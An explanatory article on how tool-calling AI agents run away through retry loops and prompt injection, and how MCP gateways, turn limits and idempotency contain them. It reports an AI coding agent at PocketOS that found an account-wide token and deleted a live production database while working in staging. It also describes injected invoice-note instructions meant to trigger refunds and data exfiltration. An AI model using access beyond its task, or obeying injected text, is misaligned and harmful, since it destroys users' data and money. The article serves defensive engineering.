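# Runaway AI agents from retry loops and prompt injection, and how gateways contain them

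## What are a tool-calling agent and a gateway?

A tool-calling agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides answering in text, it can ask ordinary software to run functions, called tools, that search a database, send an email or move money. It works in a loop, choosing a step, reading the result and choosing the next, until something stops it. Runaway behaviour occurs when nothing effective stops the agent and its actions continue or escalate beyond what the user asked for. For example, it may repeat a failing payment forty times or follow instructions that a stranger hid in a document. One way to contain a runaway agent is a gateway, a checkpoint outside the model that can allow, change, delay, count or refuse the tool calls that pass through it.

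### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the rule is that "the model never runs anything on its own". What the model can do is write a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Other code has to pick up the request and carry it out. The cycle goes like this:

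1. The code around the model assembles the context, which holds the operator's instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model takes in the context and produces either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
3. If there is a tool call, the code runs the function.
4. The code adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model.
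5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a response with no tool call in it, or stops for some other reason, such as reaching a length limit.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, Codex sends the model the whole conversation again with the newest result at the end, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text a model can handle at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The agent's only memory of earlier attempts is the text sent to the model.

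In this plain form of the loop, the model's output determines when the work ends. Anthropic caps the number of iterations for tools that run on its own servers, but the basic recipe has no cap, so developers who write the loop themselves have to add one.

In an invented example, a software company gives its support staff a billing agent with four tools: `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` (up to $200), `delete_record` and `send_email`. An employee tells the agent that the customer on invoice 4471 paid twice for a $60 subscription, and asks it to refund the duplicate payment and let the customer know.

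On the first pass, the model requests `read_invoice` for number 4471. The code fetches the invoice, which lists two payments of $60, the customer's email address and a free-text note she added at checkout. All of that is in the context on the second pass, when the model requests `issue_refund` for $60 and the payment system returns a confirmation number. On the third pass, the model requests `send_email` with a short message to the customer. On the fourth, it requests no tool and tells the employee the refund is on its way.

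The model ran four times and produced three tool calls. Reading the invoice changed nothing, but the refund and the email are side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent, and the loop has no step that undoes them. The agent did not call `delete_record`, but only because nothing led the model to choose it.

### How the agent reaches its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that before Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, each agent framework had its own format, so toolmakers had to write an adapter for every one. MCP has spread quickly, and its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

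Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that manages the model and the conversation. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A server is a program that offers a set of tools. The billing agent might have one server for the billing system and another for email.

Two kinds of request matter most here, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines both. With `tools/list`, a client asks a server what it offers, and the server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. With `tools/call`, the client asks the server to run one. Leaving out some metadata that every request must carry, the refund would look like this:

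```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "4471", "amount_usd": 60 }
  }
}
```

The model chooses tools from that listing alone and cannot inspect the code behind them, a limitation that *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) calls a visibility gap. If the description of `issue_refund` omits the fact that a second call pays the customer again, the model may have no other source for that information.

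The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The July version made two changes that affect gateways. Clients that connect over HTTP must now copy the method and tool name into the request's headers, so a gateway can sort, count or refuse calls without opening the body. The July version also removed sessions. Earlier versions began with a handshake and could give the connection an identifier, but now each request is independent. That makes large systems easier to run, but the protocol no longer links calls that belong to the same piece of work, so somebody has to supply that link for the gateway.

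### Retries and injected instructions

A retry repeats a step that failed or appeared to fail. When an error appears in its context, the model can request the call again. The code around the model can also resend a request that got no answer, and this may never appear in the model's context.

MCP encourages retries by the model. When a tool fails, for example because a date has the wrong format, the server returns the error as a tool result. The specification recommends that clients pass this error to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. A server may also reply that it needs more information, in which case the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. So a repeated call doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls but doesn't set a specific limit.

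In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool result, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. An attacker could reach the billing agent through the note on the invoice. The customer wrote the note, and `read_invoice` puts it in the same context as the employee's request.

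Older software has a proper fix for a similar problem. A programmer can fix the form of a database command in advance and leave slots for the customer's input, which the database will never run as a command. A language model has no such slots, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because nothing inside the model separates data from instructions.

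Developers try to add this separation by labeling each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool, and training the model to give some roles priority over others. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes this ranking as a training objective, which makes the model more likely to follow the ranking but does not guarantee that it will.

Some evidence suggests that the labels fail because models judge a text's role partly by its style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it was assigning to a piece of text. When text written in the style of a user arrived under a tool label, the classifiers still put the probability of "user" at between 79% and 88% in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack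 succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In another of their tests, most models followed a plain injection in 2% of attempts or fewer, but an attacker can keep rewording it and trying again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly classes most current defences as best-effort heuristics that nobody can prove will hold.

### The gateway and its view

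If the model cannot reliably enforce the boundary, something outside the model has to limit what it can do. A gateway for MCP sits between the client and the tool servers. The client connects to the gateway as if it were the only server, and the gateway forwards each permitted call to the server that offers the tool. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven implementations, including one from Amazon Web Services. Some present every tool to the agent in a single list, and others give the agent a search function for finding the ones it needs.

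MCP makes the gateway's position convenient because every tool call uses the same method, whichever agent sent it. The gateway can also act before an agent makes a call. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) removes tools from the listing if the agent's role does not permit them, then checks again when a call arrives. A support-desk agent's listing might therefore leave out `delete_record`. If the gateway's rules are ordinary code, text that misleads the model does not change them.

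When the billing agent issues a refund, the gateway sees the tool name, the arguments and then the payment system's confirmation. MCP requests also carry the client's name, but the client supplies that name itself, so a gateway that must identify the caller reliably should use a credential it can verify. The gateway can see the history of calls only to the extent that it records them and can tell which ones belong together.

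The gateway has more information about a request than the back-end systems do. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) notes that back-end systems check only the identity of the MCP server. They have no information about which agent started the request or why. A payment system therefore can't distinguish a refund the employee wanted from one prompted by instructions in an invoice note.

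They may look the same to the gateway as well. MCP deliberately keeps the full conversation with the host, so the employee's sentence about a duplicate payment is not sent with the call. If the model misreads the number and refunds invoice 4417, the gateway receives a well-formed request for $60 from a known caller. Even a complete transcript would lack anything the employee had in mind but did not type, such as that this customer had already been refunded by phone.

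A gateway also misses actions that don't pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, and the model usually gets their results before the operator's software receives anything. A fetched page could therefore bring a prompt injection into the model's context without passing through the operator's gateway. Codex runs shell commands directly on the user's machine. If the billing agent had a shell and could find a stored password for the payment system, it could issue refunds without making an MCP call.

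"Gateway" can also mean a gateway for model calls, which stands between an application and the company that supplies the model. Tetrate's *LLM Gateway vs. AI Gateway vs. MCP Gateway* distinguishes this kind, which handles such things as switching between suppliers and counting tokens, from a gateway for tool calls, which controls which tools an agent may reach. "AI gateway" increasingly means both, and some products do both. For example, the open-source project agentgateway handles model traffic, MCP traffic and ordinary web traffic through the same proxy, according to its *About* page.

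A gateway that handles model calls as well as tool calls receives the employee's request and the text of the invoice, because the agent resends the conversation with every model call. It can also measure what the model costs to run, which a gateway for tool calls alone cannot. A gateway that handles only model calls receives the model's request for a refund but cannot control the payment if the tool call goes straight to the server.

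### Two ways to run away

Suppose the payment system sends the $60 but the confirmation gets lost. The model receives a timeout, treats the refund as failed and requests it again, and the next confirmation gets lost too. This is a retry loop. It can happen without an attacker if there is a fault and no effective bound, which is a limit that covers the whole repeated path and does not rely on the model to stop.

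Now suppose everything works, but the note on the invoice contains instructions to refund $200 and email the customer's records to an outside address. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, it will read the records, issue the refund and send the email without any errors. This is prompt injection, and it does need an attacker who can put text where the agent will read it.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction among the risks of MCP, classing runaway loops as safety failures and injection as a security attack. It warns that the two overlap in practice, as when a planted document causes a model to wrongly treat deleting a database as permitted. A gateway can often catch a retry loop by counting identical calls. But an injected run may consist of three different calls, each within the agent's permissions, which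 counting repetitions won't detect. An attacker can also use injected text to start a loop.

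## Why does an agent keep repeating a call?

An agent repeats a call when some part of the system treats the work as unfinished and nothing effective limits the attempts. Several parts can retry the same step, each without information about the others' retries.

### Where the repetition starts

The simplest repetition happens in client code. If the tool server doesn't answer the billing agent's refund request within, say, ten seconds, the client may send it again, because many network faults clear up on their own. The model receives only one result.

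Developers often need a model's output in a fixed format, such as a list of steps that another program can read. A repair loop asks the model again when the output doesn't fit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026) searched open-source agent projects for loops that might never end, and found a repair loop in LiteRAG. Its code asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse one, ignoring parsing errors. If a later check rejects the plan, the code starts again. A model that makes the same formatting mistake every time will keep receiving the same request.

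An NVIDIA virtual assistant has a similar loop. If the model returns an empty response, the code adds a message telling it to respond with a real output, then calls the model again. Each failed attempt lengthens the conversation, so the next call costs more.

The model can also mistake a permanent error for a temporary one. A timeout may not happen again, but a request for an invoice that doesn't exist will fail every time. In conventional retry code, a programmer can list in advance which error codes to retry, but the model has to judge from the wording of the error. Suppose an employee asks for a $250 refund, which is over the tool's $200 limit, and the server returns only "refund failed". If the tool's description leaves out the limit, the model can't tell from its context that the amount is the problem. It may send the same request again, or send it with a different stated reason. Every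 version fails, and a gateway that looks for identical calls may not recognise the variations as one loop.

Sometimes an agent repeats a call that worked because it then reads out-of-date information. The billing agent might issue a refund, then call `read_invoice` to check it. If `read_invoice` uses a copy of the database that updates every few minutes, the invoice will not show the refund yet, and the model may issue another. No call in this loop returns an error, so a control that counts failures won't detect it.

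Loops can also form between agents. If the billing agent emails a customer whose own agent handles the inbox, each reply can prompt another, and the two agents could exchange thank-you messages all night. The same thing happens inside a single product when one agent delegates a task to a second, which hands it back. Hou and colleagues found 14 conversations between agents, across 13 projects, that had no effective limit on turns.

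### How attempts multiply

Retries at different levels multiply. Suppose the payment system is down and three parts of the billing agent's setup each make up to three attempts. The model requests a refund three times, the client sends each request to the tool server up to three times, and the tool server tries the payment system three times for each call it receives.

| Step | Attempts for each request from above | Most requests in total |
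|---|---:|---:|
| The model requests a refund | 3 | 3 |
| The client sends the call through the gateway | 3 | 9 |
| The tool server contacts the payment system | 3 | 27 |

If three levels each make up to three attempts, one intended action can produce up to 27 requests to the payment system (3 × 3 × 3). In general, the maximum is the product of the number of attempts at each level. This maximum is easy to underestimate when settings count retries instead of attempts. Three retries after a first attempt make four attempts, and three levels of four attempts can produce 64 requests.

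The total reaches 27 only if the fault lasts throughout and each level retries when the one below it fails. If the payment system recovers on the fifth request and its confirmation reaches the model, the retries stop. But the multiplication does the most harm during a long outage, because it sends a struggling system many times its normal traffic.

The 27 attempts can happen without anyone choosing that number. The client's developer chose three attempts and the tool server's developer chose three, and both choices look reasonable. The records are also misleading, because the model's context contains only three failed refunds and the gateway's log only nine calls, while the payment system receives all 27. A gateway in this position can't count the retries that happen behind the tool server.

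Developers usually put a growing pause between attempts, a technique called exponential backoff, and often add a random delay so that many clients don't retry at the same moment. This gives an overloaded system time to recover, but it doesn't reduce the maximum number of attempts. If the client and tool server each wait one second before the second attempt and two seconds before the third, the tool server's three attempts take 3 seconds, not counting the time the calls take. The client's three rounds take 12 seconds, and the model's three requests take 36 seconds, over which the payment system still gets 27 requests.

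Retries don't multiply if only one level retries and the others pass the error up as final. If only the tool server retries, and the model reports the failure to the employee, the payment system gets three requests. But while the client and tool server have retry limits in their settings, the model has none unless a developer adds one around it. If the model requests the refund 40 times instead of three, and the client and tool server each try three times, the maximum becomes 40 × 3 × 3, or 360 requests.

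### Loops with no effective bound

Hou and colleagues call this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a path in an agent's code that can repeatedly trigger costly actions, such as model and tool calls, or keep adding to the agent's stored state, often the conversation history, without an effective limit. "Infinite" refers to the missing limit, so a loop that happens to end after six passes still counts if nothing would have prevented a seventh.

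Their main example is in an open-source project called bisheng. It involves a piece of code that connects the project to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each response from the model comes with a finish reason, a label that records why the response ended. The value `tool_calls` means that the model has requested a tool. Simplified, the code works like this:

```python
finish_reason = None
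while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    response = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = response.finish_reason
    for call in response.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(response)
            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return response
```

On the first pass, the finish reason is empty, so the code calls the model. If the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation. The finish reason is now `tool_calls`, so the `while` loop runs again and sends the longer conversation to the model. The loop repeats until a response has a different finish reason.

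The `break` exits only the inner `for` loop. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the code adds nothing to the conversation, and the outer loop sends the model the same messages again. The model will most likely respond with the same request.

The loop's exit depends on the model's output. In ordinary use the model will probably reach it, but an effective bound has to hold even when the output is wrong. A limit of ten passes would end the loop whatever the model produced.

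An exit that the model usually takes isn't enough to prevent a runaway loop, because the passes aren't independent. Whatever led the model to request the tool on one pass, such as a confusing error or an unsuitable tool description, is normally still in the conversation on the next. If the model had an independent one-in-two chance of stopping on each pass, the chance of its still running after 20 passes would be about one in a million. In practice, the loop may end almost at once for most requests but hardly ever for a few, and testing on ordinary requests would tend to miss those few.

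### What a search of 6,549 projects found

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such loops by analysing an agent's code without running it. Searching for the word `while` would miss some loops, because in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, a developer can create a loop without a loop statement by connecting a model step to a tool step and the tool step back to the model. The search would also flag many harmless loops, such as one that reads a list page by page.

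IAL-Scan first extracts the relevant parts of the program, including loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state and limits. It joins them into a graph, adding the connections that the framework makes implicitly. It then looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. For each group, it checks whether the repeated path reaches something costly or makes the stored state grow, what decides whether the path repeats, and whether a limit covers the whole path. Finally, a language model filters out candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

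The researchers collected 6,549 Python projects from GitHub that had at least one star and used one of eight agent frameworks. They left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. IAL-Scan's code analysis found 340 candidate failures, and the language model cut these to 74. Two researchers reviewed each one independently, agreed on 94.6% of them, and then discussed the rest. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

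| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry with no limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent with no limit | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

Unbounded retries and unbounded tool calls make up almost half of the total. The researchers judged that the loop could run up large charges for model use in 65 of the 68 cases and fill the model's context window in 19. All 68 lacked a strong bound by definition, so this isn't a finding about causes. LangGraph and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, account for 45 of the failures, which may reflect how many projects use them more than how safe they are.

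Forty-seven projects out of 6,549 is about 0.7%, but this is not an estimate of how common the problem is. It could be too low, because the researchers measured how many of IAL-Scan's findings were right, not how many failures it missed. Two other methods, Codex and direct questions to a language model, found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, but the researchers compared the methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already produced a candidate.

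The language-model filter also varies from run to run. Three runs of the process returned 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The search also excluded loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the calls, such as when an agent tries a different but equally useless query on every pass.

The figure could instead be too high as a measure of actual runaways. IAL-Scan finds code that permits an endless loop, but the researchers did not count how often deployed agents enter one. A project may have the flaw and never receive the input that triggers it. A project with one star may have no users, while a flaw in a popular product could affect thousands of people. The study shows that the flaw exists in real projects built with each of the eight frameworks, including one from a large company.

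### Turn limits and the paths they miss

Most frameworks already have a limit developers could use. LangChain has `max_iterations`, CrewAI has `max_iter`, and LangGraph has a recursion limit. OpenAI's Agents SDK has `max_turns` and raises an error when a run exceeds it. These settings count passes through the agent loop or steps in a workflow, and the count doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

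Such limits can work well. The six IAL-Scan findings that reviewers rejected all involved loops with an effective bound. One relied on a default limit of three iterations, and another allowed only two tool calls. But developers can leave a limit out, switch it off or set it so high that it rarely matters. Choosing the number is also hard, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one legitimate request. A limit low enough to stop a bad loop quickly could interrupt good work.

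A limit can also miss the loop that repeats the call. Suppose the billing agent has a limit of ten turns, and a separate program checks whether the refund appears on the invoice. If it doesn't, the program starts the agent again. Each run counts from zero, so the agent never exceeds ten turns, but the program can restart it indefinitely. Hou and colleagues give a similar case, in which an outer evaluator keeps calling an inner agent and the limit covers only the inner agent. The limit has to apply to the evaluator's loop as well.

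Software below the agent can also repeat calls. In the payment example, the payment system received 27 refund requests, but a turn limit would count only three because it tracks only the agent's turns.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce a default budget wherever a loop can form, carry it along the whole repeated path, and warn developers about loops with no such limit. They advise developers to put caps and timeouts on retries and repairs as well as the agent's turns, and to limit how large the history can grow.

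Even a turn limit in the right place doesn't put a fixed limit on cost, because the agent normally resends the conversation with every model call, so later turns tend to cost more. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, in which the first turn costs about $0.001 and turn 100 costs about $0.50. If the cost per turn rose in a straight line, the 100 turns would cost about $25 in total, compared with $0.10 if every turn cost as much as the first.

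### What users have reported

For *Token Budgets*, the independent researcher Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for overruns that people had experienced. The resulting catalogue has 110 entries from 2023 to 2026, of which Khan classes 63 as confirmed overruns. Most of the other 47 are cases where maintainers acknowledged that their project lacked a working spending control, or where users asked for one.

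Retry loops are the largest of the catalogue's eight groups, with 27 of the 110 entries, across 12 frameworks. Problems with seeing or measuring costs come next, with 22. The 27 are counted from all the entries, not only the 63 confirmed overruns, so it doesn't follow that 27 users suffered a runaway retry loop.

Losses vary widely between cases. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. Compaction uses the model but needs no tool call, so a gateway that handles only tool calls could not stop this loop. The largest reported loss, about $2,150, came from one user of another project and dominates the catalogue's total.

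Khan chose projects partly because they had a budget setting or a report of runaway spending, then searched them for terms such as "infinite loop", "recursion" and "runaway". This search may find more loops than problems that users describe in other words. Khan therefore claims that overruns recur across independent projects, but makes no claim about what share of deployments they affect.

As a partial check, Khan also looked at 20 agent projects ranked by number of stars, without requiring a complaint about costs. Twelve had at least one candidate case. This suggests the problem isn't confined to the projects in the main catalogue, though only one person classified these cases, and the evidence for many was just a title and first comment.

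The size of the retry group is also uncertain because the groups overlap. Two people independently assigned the 110 entries to the eight groups, and their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well on problems with measuring costs and on high costs from images and other media, but not on retry loops. An entry about an agent that retries a call while its context grows could reasonably belong in either of two groups.

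The raters agreed much more closely, at 0.84, when they labelled the type of report, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request. Those labels don't correspond exactly to the 63 confirmed overruns, and Khan warns that the distinction between an unfixed bug and a feature request is the least reliable. The catalogue is good evidence that retry loops have cost people money in many frameworks, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking.

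Khan found no case in which a control prevented an overrun before any user paid for it. This isn't very surprising, because people seldom file bug reports about overruns that were prevented. Maintainers often fixed a reported bug within a day or two, but a loop can spend the money much faster.

### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's security company, describes a much larger loss. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. No attacker was involved. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted active business transactions.

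*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post from a small company that runs its own agents, is the fullest public retelling of the trigger. According to the post, a global financial-services company was using the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the data should have been, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the problem. The post relies on the Mandiant report, so it adds detail but not independent confirmation.

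If that account is right, the agent treated a permanent error as a temporary one. Retrying could not restore the missing value, so the agent needed to skip the record or ask a person about it.

Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, and a model usually takes more than a quarter of a second to read a result and choose another action. The agent was probably also making calls in parallel, or other code was repeating them. The average price was about $3.30 a call. A limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to about $670, if the early calls cost as much as the later ones.

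Churchill recommends that an agent check a spending limit and a call-rate limit before each paid action, and that it stop and alert a person if the next call would exceed either. The agent should also stop when it meets an error it can't resolve. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's general advice for defenders includes monitoring agents' token use and API calls, and tracking what AI workloads cost.

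Only fast monitoring could have helped. InfoQ (2026) reports that on Amazon's cloud, a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost takes a day to reach the billing data. The accounting agent's cloud provider may have had different delays, but with a one-day delay, a billing alert would have arrived long after the loop ended. An alert based on the calls themselves could have arrived in time to save most of the money, though at more than $800 a minute, a five-minute delay would still have cost over $4,000.

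A spending limit would not necessarily have protected the company's records. Churchill reports that the agent could write directly to the internal billing databases, so even a few cheap calls could have changed live data. Churchill suggests letting such an agent propose corrections and having a person or a separate check apply them.

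## When does a repeated or mistaken call do lasting damage?

A call does lasting damage when it changes something outside the agent and nobody can undo the change, or nobody notices it in time. The number of calls doesn't reliably show how much damage was done. A single call to `delete_record` with the wrong record number could destroy a customer's history. The billing agent could call `read_invoice` a thousand times without changing any account.

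### What each call changes

| Type of call | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read_invoice` | Nothing, though the call may cost money |
| Reversible write | `delete_record`, if the system keeps deleted records for 30 days | Someone has to notice within 30 days |
| Irreversible write | `delete_record`, if the system erases them at once | A separate backup, if there is one |
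| Action that reaches outsiders | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | The cooperation of the person who received it |

`delete_record` appears twice because the tool's name doesn't show whether a deletion is reversible, which depends on the system behind the tool. Overwriting data can be as permanent as deleting it. In the forum thread *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a user called denseflux reports asking an agent to set up a new program alongside a live application. The agent gave the new program the address of the live database, which was then overwritten, and there was no backup.

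Refunds and emails are harder to classify. The company can ask a customer to return $200, but it has no command that takes the money back. It can't unsend an email, but it can send a correction.

### Which calls are safe to repeat?

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. If the operation takes the system from state *s* to state *f*(*s*), this means that *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*.

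| Call | After one call | After two calls | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set invoice 4471 to "paid" | Invoice is "paid" | Invoice is "paid" | Yes |
| Refund $200 | Customer has $200 | Customer has $400 | No |
| Delete record 4471 | Record 4471 is gone | Record 4471 is gone | Yes |
| Delete the oldest record | One record is gone | Two records are gone | No |

A call to delete "the oldest record" targets a different record each time it runs, so 40 identical calls would delete 40 records. It is safer to look up the oldest record's number once and then delete by number, so that a retry can only target the same record.

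The definition covers the system's state, not its reply. A second attempt to delete record 4471 may return "record not found", which a model could read as a failure and respond to by looking for a similar record to delete. The definition also assumes that nothing else happens between the calls. A delayed retry could set invoice 4471 back to "paid" after an employee has changed it to "disputed". And if the billing system emails the customer whenever anyone sets a status, each retry sends another email even when the invoice's status stays the same.

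Idempotence also doesn't protect against choosing the wrong target. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's record, one call does as much harm as 40 would. The documentation for Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for building MCP servers, labels its example delete tool both destructive and idempotent.

### The refund that may have gone through

Suppose an employee asks the billing agent to refund $200 to a customer who is owed that amount. As in the earlier $60 example, the payment system sends the money, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent retries after a timeout. The customer receives $400. The tool's $200 limit doesn't prevent this, because each call is within that limit.

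The retry would have been right if the first request had never reached the payment system:

| What happened to the first request | Total refunded if the agent retries | Total refunded if the agent stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| It never arrived | $200 | $0 |
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | $400 | $200 |

In both cases the model's context contains the same timeout message, so no rule based only on that message can give the right total in both rows. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem by reasoning harder. The missing fact is in the payment system, so the agent has to check there before it tries again.

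Checking for the refund before retrying can also mislead the agent. It may read a copy that doesn't show the refund yet, as with the out-of-date invoice in the previous section. The refund may also still be in progress. If the client gives up after ten seconds and the refund takes thirty, a check at twelve seconds will find no refund, and a retry then will produce a second one. The check is reliable only if the payment system can also report requests it hasn't finished.

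The July 2026 version of MCP leaves this problem to tool developers. In earlier versions, a client that lost its connection could sometimes reconnect and collect the reply it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of that feature. If the stream carrying a response breaks, the request is lost, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new ID, even if the tool moves money. The server therefore can't use the ID to recognise the second refund as a repeat of the first.

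Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* also requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation. The server should stop work "as soon as practical" and must send no further messages about the request. If a payment has already gone out, stopping work doesn't reverse it, and the confirmation will never arrive.

An official extension to MCP partly solves this problem. The server can return a handle for a long-running task, which the client can use to check the task's status instead of repeating the call. But if the reply containing the handle is lost, the client can't do this. In a migration guide, the AI vendor CometAPI recommends an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. It also warns servers not to complete a purchase or deletion before requesting more information from the client, since the client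 will respond by sending the original call again.

### What MCP's hints tell a client

A client could retry more safely if it knew which tools are idempotent. MCP lets a server attach four hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing. `destructiveHint` marks one that can destroy something rather than only add to it. `idempotentHint` marks one that is safe to call again with the same arguments. `openWorldHint` marks one that interacts with people or systems outside a closed domain.

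If a server leaves the hints out, the defaults assume the worst, namely that the tool can write, may destroy, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside. For the billing agent, an honest developer might write:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Yes | – | – | No |
| `issue_refund` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `delete_record` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
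| `send_email` | No | No | No | Yes |

A refund counts as non-destructive, even if it can't be reversed, because it adds a payment and deletes nothing. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore issue refunds and send emails without asking. MCP Blog (2026), a developer's site, describes proposed hints that would partly address this. One would separate tools whose effects can be undone, such as moving a file to the trash, from those whose effects can't. Another would mark tools that send data outside the system.

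A wrong hint can be worse than no hint. According to the blog post, a client can treat a tool marked with `idempotentHint` as "safe to retry on failure". If the developer of `issue_refund` sets the hint by mistake, a client that follows it will retry after the lost confirmation and pay the customer twice. A malicious server could also label a tool read-only when it actually deletes files.

The current specification therefore requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for MCP's C# software kit, states that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned what a client could do with a hint it can't trust. That depends on who runs the server. A company can reasonably rely on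 hints from its own billing server, where the main risk is a careless label, but should ignore hints from a server that someone recently downloaded.

Even accurate hints don't enforce anything. Many servers ship without hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Developers of autonomous agents often see confirmations as unwelcome interruptions and prefer to restrict the environment the agent runs in.

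### One call at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

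AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent had been working on a task in staging, a test environment separate from the live one. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it. On the user's machine it found a Railway API token, a credential that lets software act on an account. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domains. In a post copied on Readwise, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the company would never have stored the token there if it had known the token could also delete live data.

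The agent used the token to send one `volumeDelete` command with the ID of the volume that stored the live database. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups attached to the volume, and Crane wrote that the newest backup the company could recover was three months old.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees with Crane's about the deletion. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but the token used here covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the design made the broadest token the easiest to create. The dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API erased them immediately.

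Accounts differ on whether PocketOS permanently lost any data. Abdelwahab reports that Railway restored "all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. A later article by the security company Cyera says some recent data was permanently lost. Railway's version is more convincing because Railway carried out the recovery and Tom's Hardware also reported that the data was back. The three-month-old backup was probably the best PocketOS had before Railway stepped in.

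That happened on Sunday evening, according to Upsun, a competitor of Railway. By then, some rental firms had been unable to find the bookings of people arriving to collect their cars, and restoring the database didn't undo that disruption.

PocketOS also couldn't have counted on the recovery. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

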